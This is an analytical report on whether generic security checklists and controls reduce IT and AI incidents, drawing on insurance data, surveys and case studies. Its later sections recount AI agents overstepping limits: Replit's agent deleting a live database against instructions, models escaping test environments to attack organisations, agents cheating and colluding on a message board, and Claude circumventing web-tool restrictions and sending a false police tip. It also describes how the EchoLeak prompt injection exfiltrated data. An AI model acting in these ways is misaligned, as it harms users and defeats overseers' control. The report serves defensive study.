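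Marsh McLennan analyzed each control in isolation, so it could not separate these influences. The broker warns readers not to add or multiply the scores, because companies tend to adopt controls together. The shop could not install the first two controls in the table and expect the benefits of both.

The results for multi-factor authentication are the most puzzling. Microsoft researchers found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99% for accounts on one of the company's business services. In Marsh McLennan's data, firms that used it for remote logins, administrator accounts and their most sensitive data had only 31% fewer claims (a signal strength of 1.44). Two of the three questions scored about 0.85 separately, which means that firms answering yes had slightly more claims than firms answering no.

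Both findings can be right because Microsoft studied accounts, while Marsh McLennan studied organisations, and an attacker needs only one way into an organisation. The shop might protect every employee's email with a second code but protect an old refund console with only a password. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* also suggests that large clients of an insurance broker may face more capable attackers, some of whom can defeat codes sent by text message. Microsoft was testing its own product, so it had a commercial reason to publish a good result, although Google also found high protection for individual accounts.

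### Having a control and running it well

From these mixed results, the review concludes that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. The two strongest predictors fit this conclusion. Every company installs patches eventually, but the safer ones install them faster. The review found no "silver bullet" product and no evidence for making particular controls compulsory.

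The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly indirect. Researchers can often measure patching speed by scanning a company's systems from outside, but they usually learn about internal controls from a questionnaire, where a "yes" may be optimistic or out of date. Some of the apparent advantage of good implementation could therefore come from better measurement. The highest score in Marsh McLennan's table also comes from a yes-or-no question.

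Newer data from the same broker test the idea more directly. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports results by degree of adoption, including for endpoint detection and response, software that watches laptops and other devices for signs of an attack. Each 25% increase in the share of workstations and laptops covered was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a company that covers all its machines would be about 27% less likely to have a breach than one that covers a quarter of them, even though both could tick the same box on a checklist.

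How companies implemented controls also mattered. Companies with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with weaker versions. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that companies also did better if their endpoint software blocked suspicious activity. For staff training, up-to-date content and realistic exercises mattered more than the number of sessions.

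One reason for the shift is that the basic controls have become so common. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) shows that, between the 2023 and 2025 reports, the share of organisations with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. When nearly every company has a control, having it no longer distinguishes safe companies from unsafe ones, though it may still prevent many attacks.

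Confounding is still a problem in the newer data. Organisations that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber event, even though rehearsals are mainly about what to do afterwards. Marsh McLennan's explanation is that planning encourages better security elsewhere. Alternatively, organisations with time for rehearsals may already have had good security.

Claims data are also limited to organisations with insurance. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an association of insurers, describes research on customers of a large US broker between 2019 and 2022. Firms with past incidents or poor scores from outside security scans were more likely to buy cover. Insurers appeared to rely on applicants' answers to questionnaires when deciding whom to insure, even though the outside scores may predict claims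 better. An insurer's confidence in a checklist is therefore not strong evidence that the checklist works.

### Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is probably the best-known attempt to reduce IT security to a short list. Its five controls are firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. To get the basic certificate, organisations complete a self-assessment that an outside assessor reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of their systems.

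The UK government chose the controls with a particular attacker in mind. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials*, officials had investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that at least one of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. They then defined the threat as an attack over the internet with publicly known tools, and consulted outside experts, who suggested many additions. Officials considered whether each addition would make a tangible difference against that threat, given that a longer list would cost organisations more, and kept the original five.

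According to the NCSC, a company that has the five controls is 92% less likely than others to claim on its cyber insurance. Feryal Clark, the cyber security minister, went further at the scheme's tenth anniversary. She said the government had always believed that the scheme improved security, and that "we can now prove that it does" (UK government, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*).

The figure does not prove that certification reduces incidents. It comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), a post by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance. Neither the post nor the NCSC's brochure gives the number of policies or claims behind it. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from a consultancy, gives an earlier version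 of the figure, an 80% reduction. That version used claims from 2022 and compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same policy.

Certified and uncertified organisations with the same policy may still differ. IASME, which runs the scheme, says in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that UK organisations with turnover below £20 million are entitled to the cover when they certify the whole organisation. They get it whether or not they were looking for insurance. Uncertified organisations presumably had to seek it out, and the US research suggests that firms often do this after an incident or when their security is getting worse. Some certified organisations may also forget they have a policy and never claim on it.

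There are also selection effects in who gets certified. In DSIT's survey, 35% of users said they first joined the scheme mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common main reason. Firms that bid for such contracts may already be better organised than average. Users also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without certification. If so, part of the difference in claims would exist even without the scheme.

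Other biases would make certification look less effective than it is. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses reported having all five controls, far more than the share with certificates, so the uncertified group probably includes many businesses that have the controls. Selection also probably doesn't explain all of a difference as large as 92%, but there is no good way to work out how much it does explain.

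DSIT's own evaluation does not settle the matter, because the consultants who carried it out did not try to measure the scheme's effect on successful attacks. They reasoned that attacks may be rare and that organisations may not disclose them. Instead, they asked 606 current and former users for their views, and 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations that had never joined the scheme were similarly confident about their own security, and the consultants suspected overconfidence. The users were not a random sample, and the consultants did not match them with the 516 organisations in the comparison group.

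The evaluation also cites technical research by Such and co-authors. In 2015 they examined 200 software vulnerabilities exploitable over the internet and found that the five controls would mitigate 99% of them. In a 2019 study of small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully mitigated 69% of the relevant vulnerabilities and partly mitigated another 29%. These results show that the list suits its threat model, but they don't measure how often certified firms suffer breaches. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* points out that the 2019 study assumed firms install patches promptly and gave every vulnerability an equal chance of selection, whereas real attackers choose the ones that work best for them.

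St James's Place, a large British pensions and life company, asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and its divisional director of cyber security reports about 80% fewer incidents. This avoids some of the selection problem, since the partners didn't each decide independently to join. But there was no comparison group, and a company making this effort may well have made other security changes at the same time.

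### Surgical checklists

Medicine has tested checklists against outcomes more directly than computer security has, with mixed results. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that after surgical teams at eight hospitals around the world began using a 19-item checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario then told its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014), writing in the same journal, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced one. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. A small benefit is still possible, and Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Both studies were before-and-after comparisons without random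 assignment, so other changes may have affected either result. The hospitals in the 2009 study had also trained their teams and worked with researchers to introduce the checklist, while Ontario's hospitals mostly reported their own compliance. They said they used the checklist in nearly every operation, but the study could not show how carefully the teams went through it.

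## Do organisations with AI security controls have fewer AI incidents?

Organisations with AI security controls may have fewer AI incidents, but the published figures are too weak to show it. In ordinary IT, researchers can compare the incident rates of firms with and without a control, but most surveys of AI incidents report only which controls the affected firms lacked. The security company Teleport did make the comparison for one control and found a very large difference, which could have several explanations. These surveys' headline results also don't separate certified firms from uncertified ones, so a buyer can't use them to tell whether a vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or an AI certification from the US body HITRUST, is any safer.

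### The 92% figure

The most quoted figure comes from an annual report on data breaches. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors, analyses and publishes it. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) says the 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of this group "lacked proper AI access controls".

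ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed reading of the report, explains that proper controls meant role-based access and multi-factor authentication on the models themselves. Role-based access limits each user to what their job requires. The article also says that 21% of firms had an AI incident. That is about 126 firms, of which about 116 lacked proper controls and 10 had them.

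In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of 600 organisations had an AI incident that led to a breach, and 97% of those said they lacked proper AI access controls. Only about two of the 78 affected firms had them. IBM's press release for the report, *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), describes this gap in two ways. The headline refers to firms "lacking proper AI access controls", but a bullet point below it refers to firms "not having AI access controls in place". A firm with weak controls fits only the first description.

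These figures do not prove cause, but some companies treat them as if they do. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling access to data, claims in *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) that the IBM report "proves" that governance failure is driving costs. IBM also overstated the findings in its 2025 press release, which says that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached". Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the data could not show what makes a breach more likely.

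### The missing comparison

The 92% figure means little unless we know how many of the other firms lacked the same controls. If 92% of those firms also lacked them, the firms with AI incidents would be typical. IBM reports that 40% of all organisations in the 2026 study used access controls on AI models and data, which allows a rough comparison.

Among firms with an AI incident, the odds of having the controls were 8 to 92, or 0.087. Among all firms, they were 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing 0.087 by 0.67 gives about 0.13.

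In a group of 1,000 breached firms with the same proportions, 400 would have access controls, and 17 of those would have had an AI incident. Of the 600 firms without access controls, 193 would have had one. The incident rates would be 4% and 32%. Taken at face value, firms with access controls were 87% less likely to have an AI incident, a reduction as large as the most favourable figures for ordinary IT.

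However, the 92% and the 40% may not measure the same thing. A firm that protects its AI data with a simple password could count among the 40% that use access controls and still lack "proper" ones. If fewer than 40% of firms had proper controls, the apparent benefit shrinks quickly:

| Share of all firms with proper controls | AI incident rate with them | AI incident rate without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
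| 40% | 4% | 32% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 8% | 24% | 0.35 |
| 8% | 21% | 21% | 1.00 |

In the last row, the controls make no difference at all.

### Why the ratio doesn't show protection

Even if both figures used the same definition, the ratio would describe only firms that had a breach of some kind. That restriction can make a useless control look effective. Suppose that AI access controls do nothing, and that 20 of 1,000 firms with them and 20 of 1,000 firms without them have an AI breach. Suppose also that the firms with controls are larger and attract more attackers, so 180 of them have some other kind of breach, compared with 40 of the firms without controls. A study of breached firms would find AI breaches at 20 out of 200 firms with controls (10%) and 20 out of 60 without (33%).

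Hindsight is another problem. Ponemon's researchers interviewed people who knew about their organisation's breach, and an AI breach is itself a reason to think the controls were not proper. If two online shops use identical support assistants with identical access rules, and a fraudster tricks one assistant into paying out $3,000, that shop's manager will probably call its access rules inadequate, while the other shop's manager may still consider them fine.

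The 87% reduction is also implausibly large given how the incidents happened. In 2026, the most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or software interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). In 2025, 17% of the affected firms reported prompt injection. Multi-factor authentication on a model would not stop a fraudulent email to the support assistant, because any customer is allowed to write to it. Access controls may well prevent some incidents and limit the damage from others, but they probably can't prevent 87% of them.

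Some biases instead make controls look less useful than they are. For example, firms that barely use AI have little reason to put access controls on it and little chance of an AI incident, so they lower the incident rate among firms without controls.

The 2025 report gives two figures for adversarial testing, in which organisations attack their own models to find weaknesses. Of the breaches involving an AI model, 23% were at organisations that did this testing, and 22% of organisations with an AI governance policy did it. The similarity of these figures doesn't establish that testing is useless, because firms that rely heavily on AI have more reason to test it and more opportunities for something to go wrong, and some may have started testing after an incident. The 92% figure likewise doesn't establish that access controls work.

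IBM also acknowledges in the 2025 report that its sampling was not scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and that the sample probably over-represents organisations with mature security programmes. ComplexDiscovery notes the same limits for 2026. The study defines a breach as an event that puts confidential records at risk, and the 2025 edition included only breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. If a fraudster persuaded the support assistant to pay out $50,000 in refunds without exposing any customer data, the study would not count it.

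### A comparison of firms with and without a control

Teleport's survey includes firms that had no incident, which makes it more useful than IBM's for this question. Teleport (2026) reports that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access it needed for the task ("least privilege"). Teleport sells access-control software and commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025.

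The overall incident rate was 59%, which implies that about 70% of firms had over-privileged AI if every firm belonged to one of the two groups. That leaves about 60 firms with least privilege, of which about 10 had an incident. These numbers are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in incident rates.

Hindsight could explain part of the link between excessive access and incidents. The same people judged their AI's access and reported the incidents, and it is easier to call an agent's access excessive after it has deleted a database. Another explanation is that firms use AI for different jobs. Pitts (2026) reports in *The Top AI Infrastructure Risks and Identity Gaps* that the most common use was answering questions and searching for information through chat tools. Software that only searches documents needs little access and can do little harm. If the shop's assistant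 could only draft replies for staff to approve, it would have fewer privileges and probably fewer incidents, but it would also do less work. A fairer test would compare two assistants that both issue refunds, one with a $50 limit and one without.

Pitts also reports incident rates for firms that use static credentials, meaning passwords and access keys that stay valid for a long time. Firms that relied on them heavily had an incident rate of 67%, compared with 47% for firms that relied on them less. Hindsight should distort these answers less, because whether a firm uses long-lived keys is a more factual question than whether its AI has too much access. The gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 59 for excessive AI access.

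Teleport's advice is still sensible, but Pitts goes too far in claiming that least privilege "can reduce AI-related incident rates by up to 4.5x", because the survey didn't test what happens when a firm changes its AI's access.

Other surveys offer weaker, mixed evidence. The consultancy BCG and its partner GLG surveyed 302 chief information security officers in March 2026. Those with seven or more AI security controls reported a "meaningful impact in mitigating threats". This finding is relevant to whether a longer checklist helps, but it is the opinion of people responsible for the controls. By contrast, DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes a survey in which financial firms had comparatively strong controls and the highest incident rate of any sector, 66%. As in ordinary IT, a high incident rate among well-protected firms doesn't show that the controls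 failed.

### Confident firms

AvePoint, which sells data governance software, and Osterman Research surveyed 750 people responsible for data, security or AI programmes. In its announcement, AvePoint (2026) reports that 82.7% were "very" or "extremely" confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the "very confident" group and 62% of the "extremely confident" group had an AI-related unauthorised access incident in the past year.

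These results are a good reason not to accept a vendor's confidence as evidence of security. They don't show that confidence predicts more incidents, because AvePoint's announcement gives no rate for less confident firms. If 90% of those firms had an incident, confidence would be mildly reassuring. The most confident group did do better than the next most confident group.

Teleport found an incident rate of 72% among confident firms, against 33% for the rest. FusionAuth, which sells login software, also found that the firms that felt most prepared were hit hardest, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*. Pitts suggests that confident firms are more likely to have deployed complex AI systems that they haven't yet secured. That seems plausible, and it would make the number and capabilities of AI systems important confounders in any study of controls.

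### What counts as an AI incident

AvePoint's headline is that 89.5% of organisations had a breach related to generative AI in the past year. Most people would take "breach" to mean that somebody got hold of data or systems they shouldn't have. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) lists a much wider range of events:

- an assistant produced inaccurate, untrustworthy or altered content (40.1% of organisations);
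- a prompt injection attack got past an assistant's safeguards (39.6%);
- a coding assistant wrote insecure code (33.6%);
- an assistant leaked sensitive data (18.5%); and
- an unauthorised party gained access to generative AI tools (4.1%).

The first item alone would include the shop's assistant telling a customer the wrong returns period. That is a real problem, but access controls would not fix it. The broader the definition, the smaller the share of incidents any one control can prevent.

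Counting suspected incidents can also change the result. In an earlier survey by Gravitee, which sells tools for managing AI agents, 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident (Gravitee, 2026). Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* gives the sample as 750 managers in the US and UK. In November, DIGIT reported that 52% of firms in Gravitee's new survey of 900 technology leaders had "experienced" an incident. The lower rate doesn't show that agents became much safer, because the earlier rate included suspected incidents.

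Counting near misses makes a similar difference. FusionAuth found that 65% of respondents had a confirmed incident related to AI and identity, and another 23% had a near miss, so counting both would give 88%. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) also reports a rate of 65%, but for incidents related to AI agents. Kiteworks' figure is the hardest to interpret because it could include incidents unrelated to AI, such as a stolen password. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026) reports that 80% of organisations had at least one "security or AI-related incident".

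The table shows how far the rate depends on the definition and on who answers.

| Survey | Respondents | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvePoint | 750 data, security and AI leaders | Any listed problem with generative AI | 89.5% |
| Gravitee, earlier survey | 750 managers | Experienced or suspected agent incident | 88% |
| Teleport | 205 security and infrastructure leaders | Confirmed or suspected AI incident | 59% |
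| DIGIT, on Gravitee's later survey | 900 technology leaders | Experienced agent incident | 52% |
| Pitts, on Teleport's survey | Same 205 leaders | Confirmed AI incident | 35% |
| ComplexDiscovery, on IBM's study | 602 breached organisations | Incident involving an AI model or application | 21% |
| AvePoint | Same 750 leaders | Unauthorised party got into generative AI tools | 4.1% |

### Studies that could answer the question

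A better study would include organisations that had no incident and record their controls before anyone knew the outcome. It would also use one definition of an incident and compare AI systems that do similar work.

A large company could do this by introducing a control in stages. Suppose a retail group runs 40 online shops, each with its own support assistant, and wants to cap automatic refunds at $50. It could add the cap to four randomly chosen shops each month until all 40 have it. Each month, researchers would compare fraud losses at the shops that have the cap with losses at those still waiting. Because the order is random, the best-run shops would be no more likely than others to get the cap first. The group would need the same monitoring at every shop from the start to keep the figures comparable. It should also check whether fraudsters move to the shops without a cap, which would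 exaggerate the benefit.

Studies of rare incidents need to be much larger. A simple randomised trial needs about 435 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly incident rate from 10% to 5%, and about 2,300 in each group for a fall from 2% to 1%. Few companies have that many similar AI systems, but a vendor of customer-support software might have thousands of clients. It could offer a new control to a random half of them and compare incident rates between everyone who was offered it, including those who declined, and everyone who wasn't. Comparing only the clients who accepted with all the others would bring back the problem that careful firms adopt more controls.

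Insurers could study whether specific controls reduce serious losses. At the start of each policy, an assessor would test the controls, for example by submitting a refund request above the limit, and record the results. A year later, researchers would compare those results with claims. Hindsight could not bias the assessments, and the study would not rely on clients' optimistic questionnaire answers. The analysis would still have to adjust for each client's size, industry and use of AI, and it would miss losses too small to claim for.

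A cheaper option would match each firm that has had an AI incident with several similar firms that haven't. Assessors would use dated system records to check which controls each firm had at the time, without knowing which firms had the incident. This would supply the comparison group that the 92% figure lacks.

To study the effect of certification, researchers could compare firms that have just passed an ISO/IEC 42001 audit with applicants still waiting for one. Both groups chose to seek certification, so they should be more alike than certified firms and firms in general. But firms often fix problems before an audit. If the waiting firms already had the same controls, the study might find no difference even if the controls worked well.

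## Would a generic checklist have prevented the AI incidents seen so far?

A generic checklist would have prevented some well-known AI incidents if the organisations had applied every item to every system. Often they hadn't, and in several cases the organisation could truthfully have ticked the relevant item the day before the incident.

It is easy to give a broadly worded checklist too much credit. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026), an article promoting a guide from the security firm Sygnia, lists six priorities: identify where the organisation uses AI, classify the risk, assign an owner, limit access, check that controls work, and prepare for incidents. In hindsight, "limit access" applies to almost any breach. A fairer test is whether following a narrower item, of the kind common in IT and AI checklists, in its ordinary sense would have prevented the harm.

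| Incident | Generic line | Would following it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox.ai hiring chatbot, 2025 | Replace default passwords and close unused accounts | Yes |
| Entry into Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Vet suppliers and limit what their software can reach | Partly |
| Replit agent's deletion of a database, 2025 | Keep development work away from live data | Very probably |
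| Anthropic's models leaving their test environments, 2026 | Isolate test systems | Yes |
| EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Limit the AI's access to data | Probably not |
| Claude's unintended actions on real websites, 2026 | Restrict agents' internet access | Partly |

### Old passwords and connected software

Paradox.ai makes the chatbot that McDonald's uses to deal with job applicants. In June 2025, two security researchers logged into one of its test accounts with an old password. Paradox acknowledges in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that nobody had used the account since 2019 and that it should have been closed. Once inside, the researchers found a second flaw that let them read applicants' chats. They downloaded seven records, five of which contained names and contact details, but they could have accessed far more. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE,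 reports in *Security flaw in McDonald's AI recruitment system exposes data of millions* that up to 64 million job applications were exposed, though Paradox says the system held chats, not applications.

INCIBE blames a default password and the lack of multi-factor authentication; the chatbot's language model was not involved. Changing the password, requiring multi-factor authentication, or closing the account would each probably have kept the researchers out.

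However, Paradox had already tightened its password rules but never applied them to this account. It had also commissioned mock attacks, which missed the second flaw. It could therefore have truthfully ticked "strong password policy" and "regular penetration testing". A more specific control would say which accounts to check and how often. For example, it would require Paradox to list, each month, every account that can open applicant records, including test accounts, and to disable any that nobody has used for 90 days. To catch the second flaw, another control would require a tester to log in as an ordinary user after every software release and request a record that the user has no right to see.

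Someone also has to be responsible for the task. Adam Pilton, an adviser at the security firm Heimdal, says in Communications of the ACM that these failures often happen when customer and vendor each assume the other will check. McDonald's blamed Paradox in a statement relayed by SC Media. Paradox called the lapse an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported other recent breaches involving Paradox employees in Vietnam, so the problem may have been wider than one forgotten account.

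The entry into Anthropic's systems, which became public in October 2026, also began with ordinary software. Cathedral, a security start-up, was using AI agents to look for flaws under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting them. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to commercial programs that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. The agents got in within 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026). Both articles draw on reporting by *The Washington Post*.

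Anthropic told the newspaper that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not the weights of its AI model Claude or customers' conversations with the model. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

Vetting the supplier might not have helped, because a supplier can't disclose a flaw it doesn't know about. Monitoring, another standard item, did help. Anthropic says it detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day. The company could have reduced the exposure further by limiting what each outside program could read. A specific version of that control would list the records each program needs, then test the limit by using the program's own access to try to open a salary file. According to 凤凰网, Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed Cathedral's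 report, thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although he considers the problem hard for everybody.

Compliance paperwork offers little protection here. In a separate case, outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Tom's Hardware traces this to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, and traces that breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM. It also reports an allegation that LiteLLM had fake security credentials from a supplier called Delve. False credentials can hide missing controls from customers who ask only for proof of compliance, though they don't let an attacker in by themselves.

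### Ordinary barriers against an AI's mistakes

Generic controls can also prevent harm when the AI itself makes the mistake. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software founders, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the user had told the agent many times to make no change without permission. But the agent had login details for the live database.

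Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline in two versions. In the first, the software's tests used the live database, so running them wiped its records; in the second, the tests used a temporary database. Agents built on five current AI models wiped the live records in about half the runs of the first version and in none of the 15 runs of the second. Separating development from live data is long-standing IT advice, and it works here without anyone needing to know why the agent disregarded its instructions.

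The rebuild isn't a perfect copy because the researchers couldn't see Replit's logs. They also tried two commercial coding products, Codex and Claude Code, which asked for permission and did no damage in three runs each. A company still shouldn't rely on an agent to ask. A specific control would block the agent's account from changing live records, and someone would test the block by trying to delete a dummy record from that account whenever its permissions changed.

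The same study offers direct evidence that specific warnings work better than general rules. In the rebuilt incidents that each model most often got wrong, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs. Repeating an existing rule in the user's message lowered this only to 67% to 80%. Adding a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database, reduced harm to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other four models still caused harm in up to 62% of runs, so even a precise warning is a poor substitute for a separate database.

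Isolation would also have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which its models left their test environments and compromised real organisations. The Record reports that Anthropic attributed them to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that left the test machines with internet access. The models' behaviour mattered too. In a later assessment, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though the company thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. A specific control would have worked whatever the model did. Before each test, the tester would try to reach an outside address from the test machine, and would not start if the connection succeeded.

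The same month, OpenAI found that agents in supposedly isolated environments could still contact each other. Its security tests had launched tens of thousands of agents in these environments. According to Wang and colleagues, agents with an impossible task tried to cheat by going through an internal software repository, where they noticed agents from other environments. One agent opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages there, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

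The team rebuilt the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed to finish their work. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for help. When it listed a read-only service instead, no agent posted. In another run, the instructions forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. The useful control is therefore to prevent agents in different environments from sharing any service they can write to, which is narrower than "isolate the test environment".

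### Where the usual lines fall short

EchoLeak is a better example for the critics. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. In 2025, researchers showed that an email from an outsider could make Copilot send private information outside the company without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Most familiar controls don't address this problem. Staff training and strong passwords don't help against an attack that requires no click or login. Limiting access would reduce how much could leak, but Copilot was reading material the user was entitled to read. The instruction "Protect against prompt injection" covers the right topic but doesn't specify a method.

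A more useful control would block the route by which the data leaves. In four similar attacks that Wang and colleagues studied, the product sent data to the attacker by loading outside content while displaying the assistant's reply. The software could refuse to load such content whenever a reply draws on private documents. To test this control, the company could put a dummy secret in a document, send the assistant a range of hostile emails and check whether the secret reaches any outside server.

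Newer models resist many known attacks. In Wang and colleagues' rebuild of EchoLeak, none of the models they tried took the harmful step, and Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the request as an attack. Across 12 rebuilt attacks on commercial products, five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs. But these were published attacks, and an attacker can write new ones. Five of eight attacks also worked on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, when the team reran them with more detail about the products. The online shop with the support assistant would need to know which model its vendor is running, and retest if the vendor switches.

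Claude's actions on real websites show a different weakness. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee; and
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool.

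Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a homicide tip, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Cutting off the internet would have prevented all of this, and Anthropic has since restricted some types of access during testing. But an agent that does research online needs some access. Someone following the instruction "restrict internet access" still has to decide which actions to block, and the link-shortening case happened despite a restriction. O'Flaherty (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, writes that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases of agents exceeding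 their scope, but here at least one control existed and failed.

Each behaviour needs a different fix. The web tool could prevent false tips by letting the agent read pages but not submit forms. It could deal with shortened links by checking each link's final destination before opening it. Neither measure would stop an agent from reading data it should have paid for. Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't tell exactly which limits would have been enough.

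### What larger collections show

Six publicised cases can't show what share of AI incidents a generic checklist would prevent. Even if three of six randomly chosen incidents were preventable, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12% to 88%. Publicised cases are also far from a random sample, because a deleted database makes the news, while a company that finds a badly configured assistant in its own systems has little reason to tell anyone.

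The total number of incidents is also much larger. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms and near-harms, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). O'Flaherty relays a report that the breaches by AI agents under review at OpenAI and Anthropic may number in the tens of thousands.

Wang and colleagues provide the most useful count of incidents by cause. They collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 incidents in which an agent's chosen action caused harm or served an attacker. Only 72 of these caused harm in real use. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers or came from AI companies' own tests.

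| Main cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions from an untrusted source | 82 | 2 |
| Took a high-impact action without a limit or confirmation | 27 | 21 |
| Went beyond the task | 27 | 10 |
| Acted on the wrong system, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Broke an explicit rule from the user | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | 30 | 9 |

Prompt injection dominates the full list largely because researchers look for it. It accounts for 76 of their 89 demonstrations, but 62 of the 72 cases of real harm had no attacker. This doesn't make prompt injection a minor risk, because a successful theft may never be discovered, whereas the owner of a deleted database notices at once.

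The labels are approximate. AI models sorted the incidents by cause, and another model, which did not see the first answers, assigned the same cause to 55 of the 72. The catalogue also contains little evidence about systems like the shop's, since only five of its 199 incidents involved customer-facing agents.

The proportions differ in other collections because they cover different kinds of incidents. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorts 133 cases from the AI Incident Database into 81 of misuse, 36 of unreliable output, 7 involving the supply chain and a few others. The shop's controls would not stop a fraudster who makes a fake video with someone else's tool. *RiskNet* (2026) draws on news reports, and 9% of its incidents are security flaws in AI systems or attacks on them.

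At the other extreme, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 6,639 labelled incidents, 95% of them from public software vulnerability databases. A vulnerability record shows that a flaw existed but not whether anyone exploited it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) treats public reports as reasonable material for studying risks but lists reporting bias as one of their key limitations. None of these collections can show how often a missing basic control harms an AI system.

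### The case for generic lists

Even so, many of these failures were ordinary, which critics of generic lists have to explain. Paradox needed to close an old account, and Replit's customer needed a separate database. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 44 of the 72 cases of real harm involved an agent acting on the wrong target or taking a major action that nothing limited. Wang and colleagues recommend giving agents no more access than they need, keeping live login details out of their reach, and requiring a person's approval for payments and destructive commands, which is similar to the advice security staff have given about human employees for decades.

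The catalogue probably understates the point, because it covers only cases where the agent's own action caused the harm and so leaves out lapses like the Paradox password. A company that neglects such basics to study exotic attacks on its language model has its priorities wrong. The shop should cap the refund tool and protect its staff accounts before it buys a product marketed as detecting malicious prompts.

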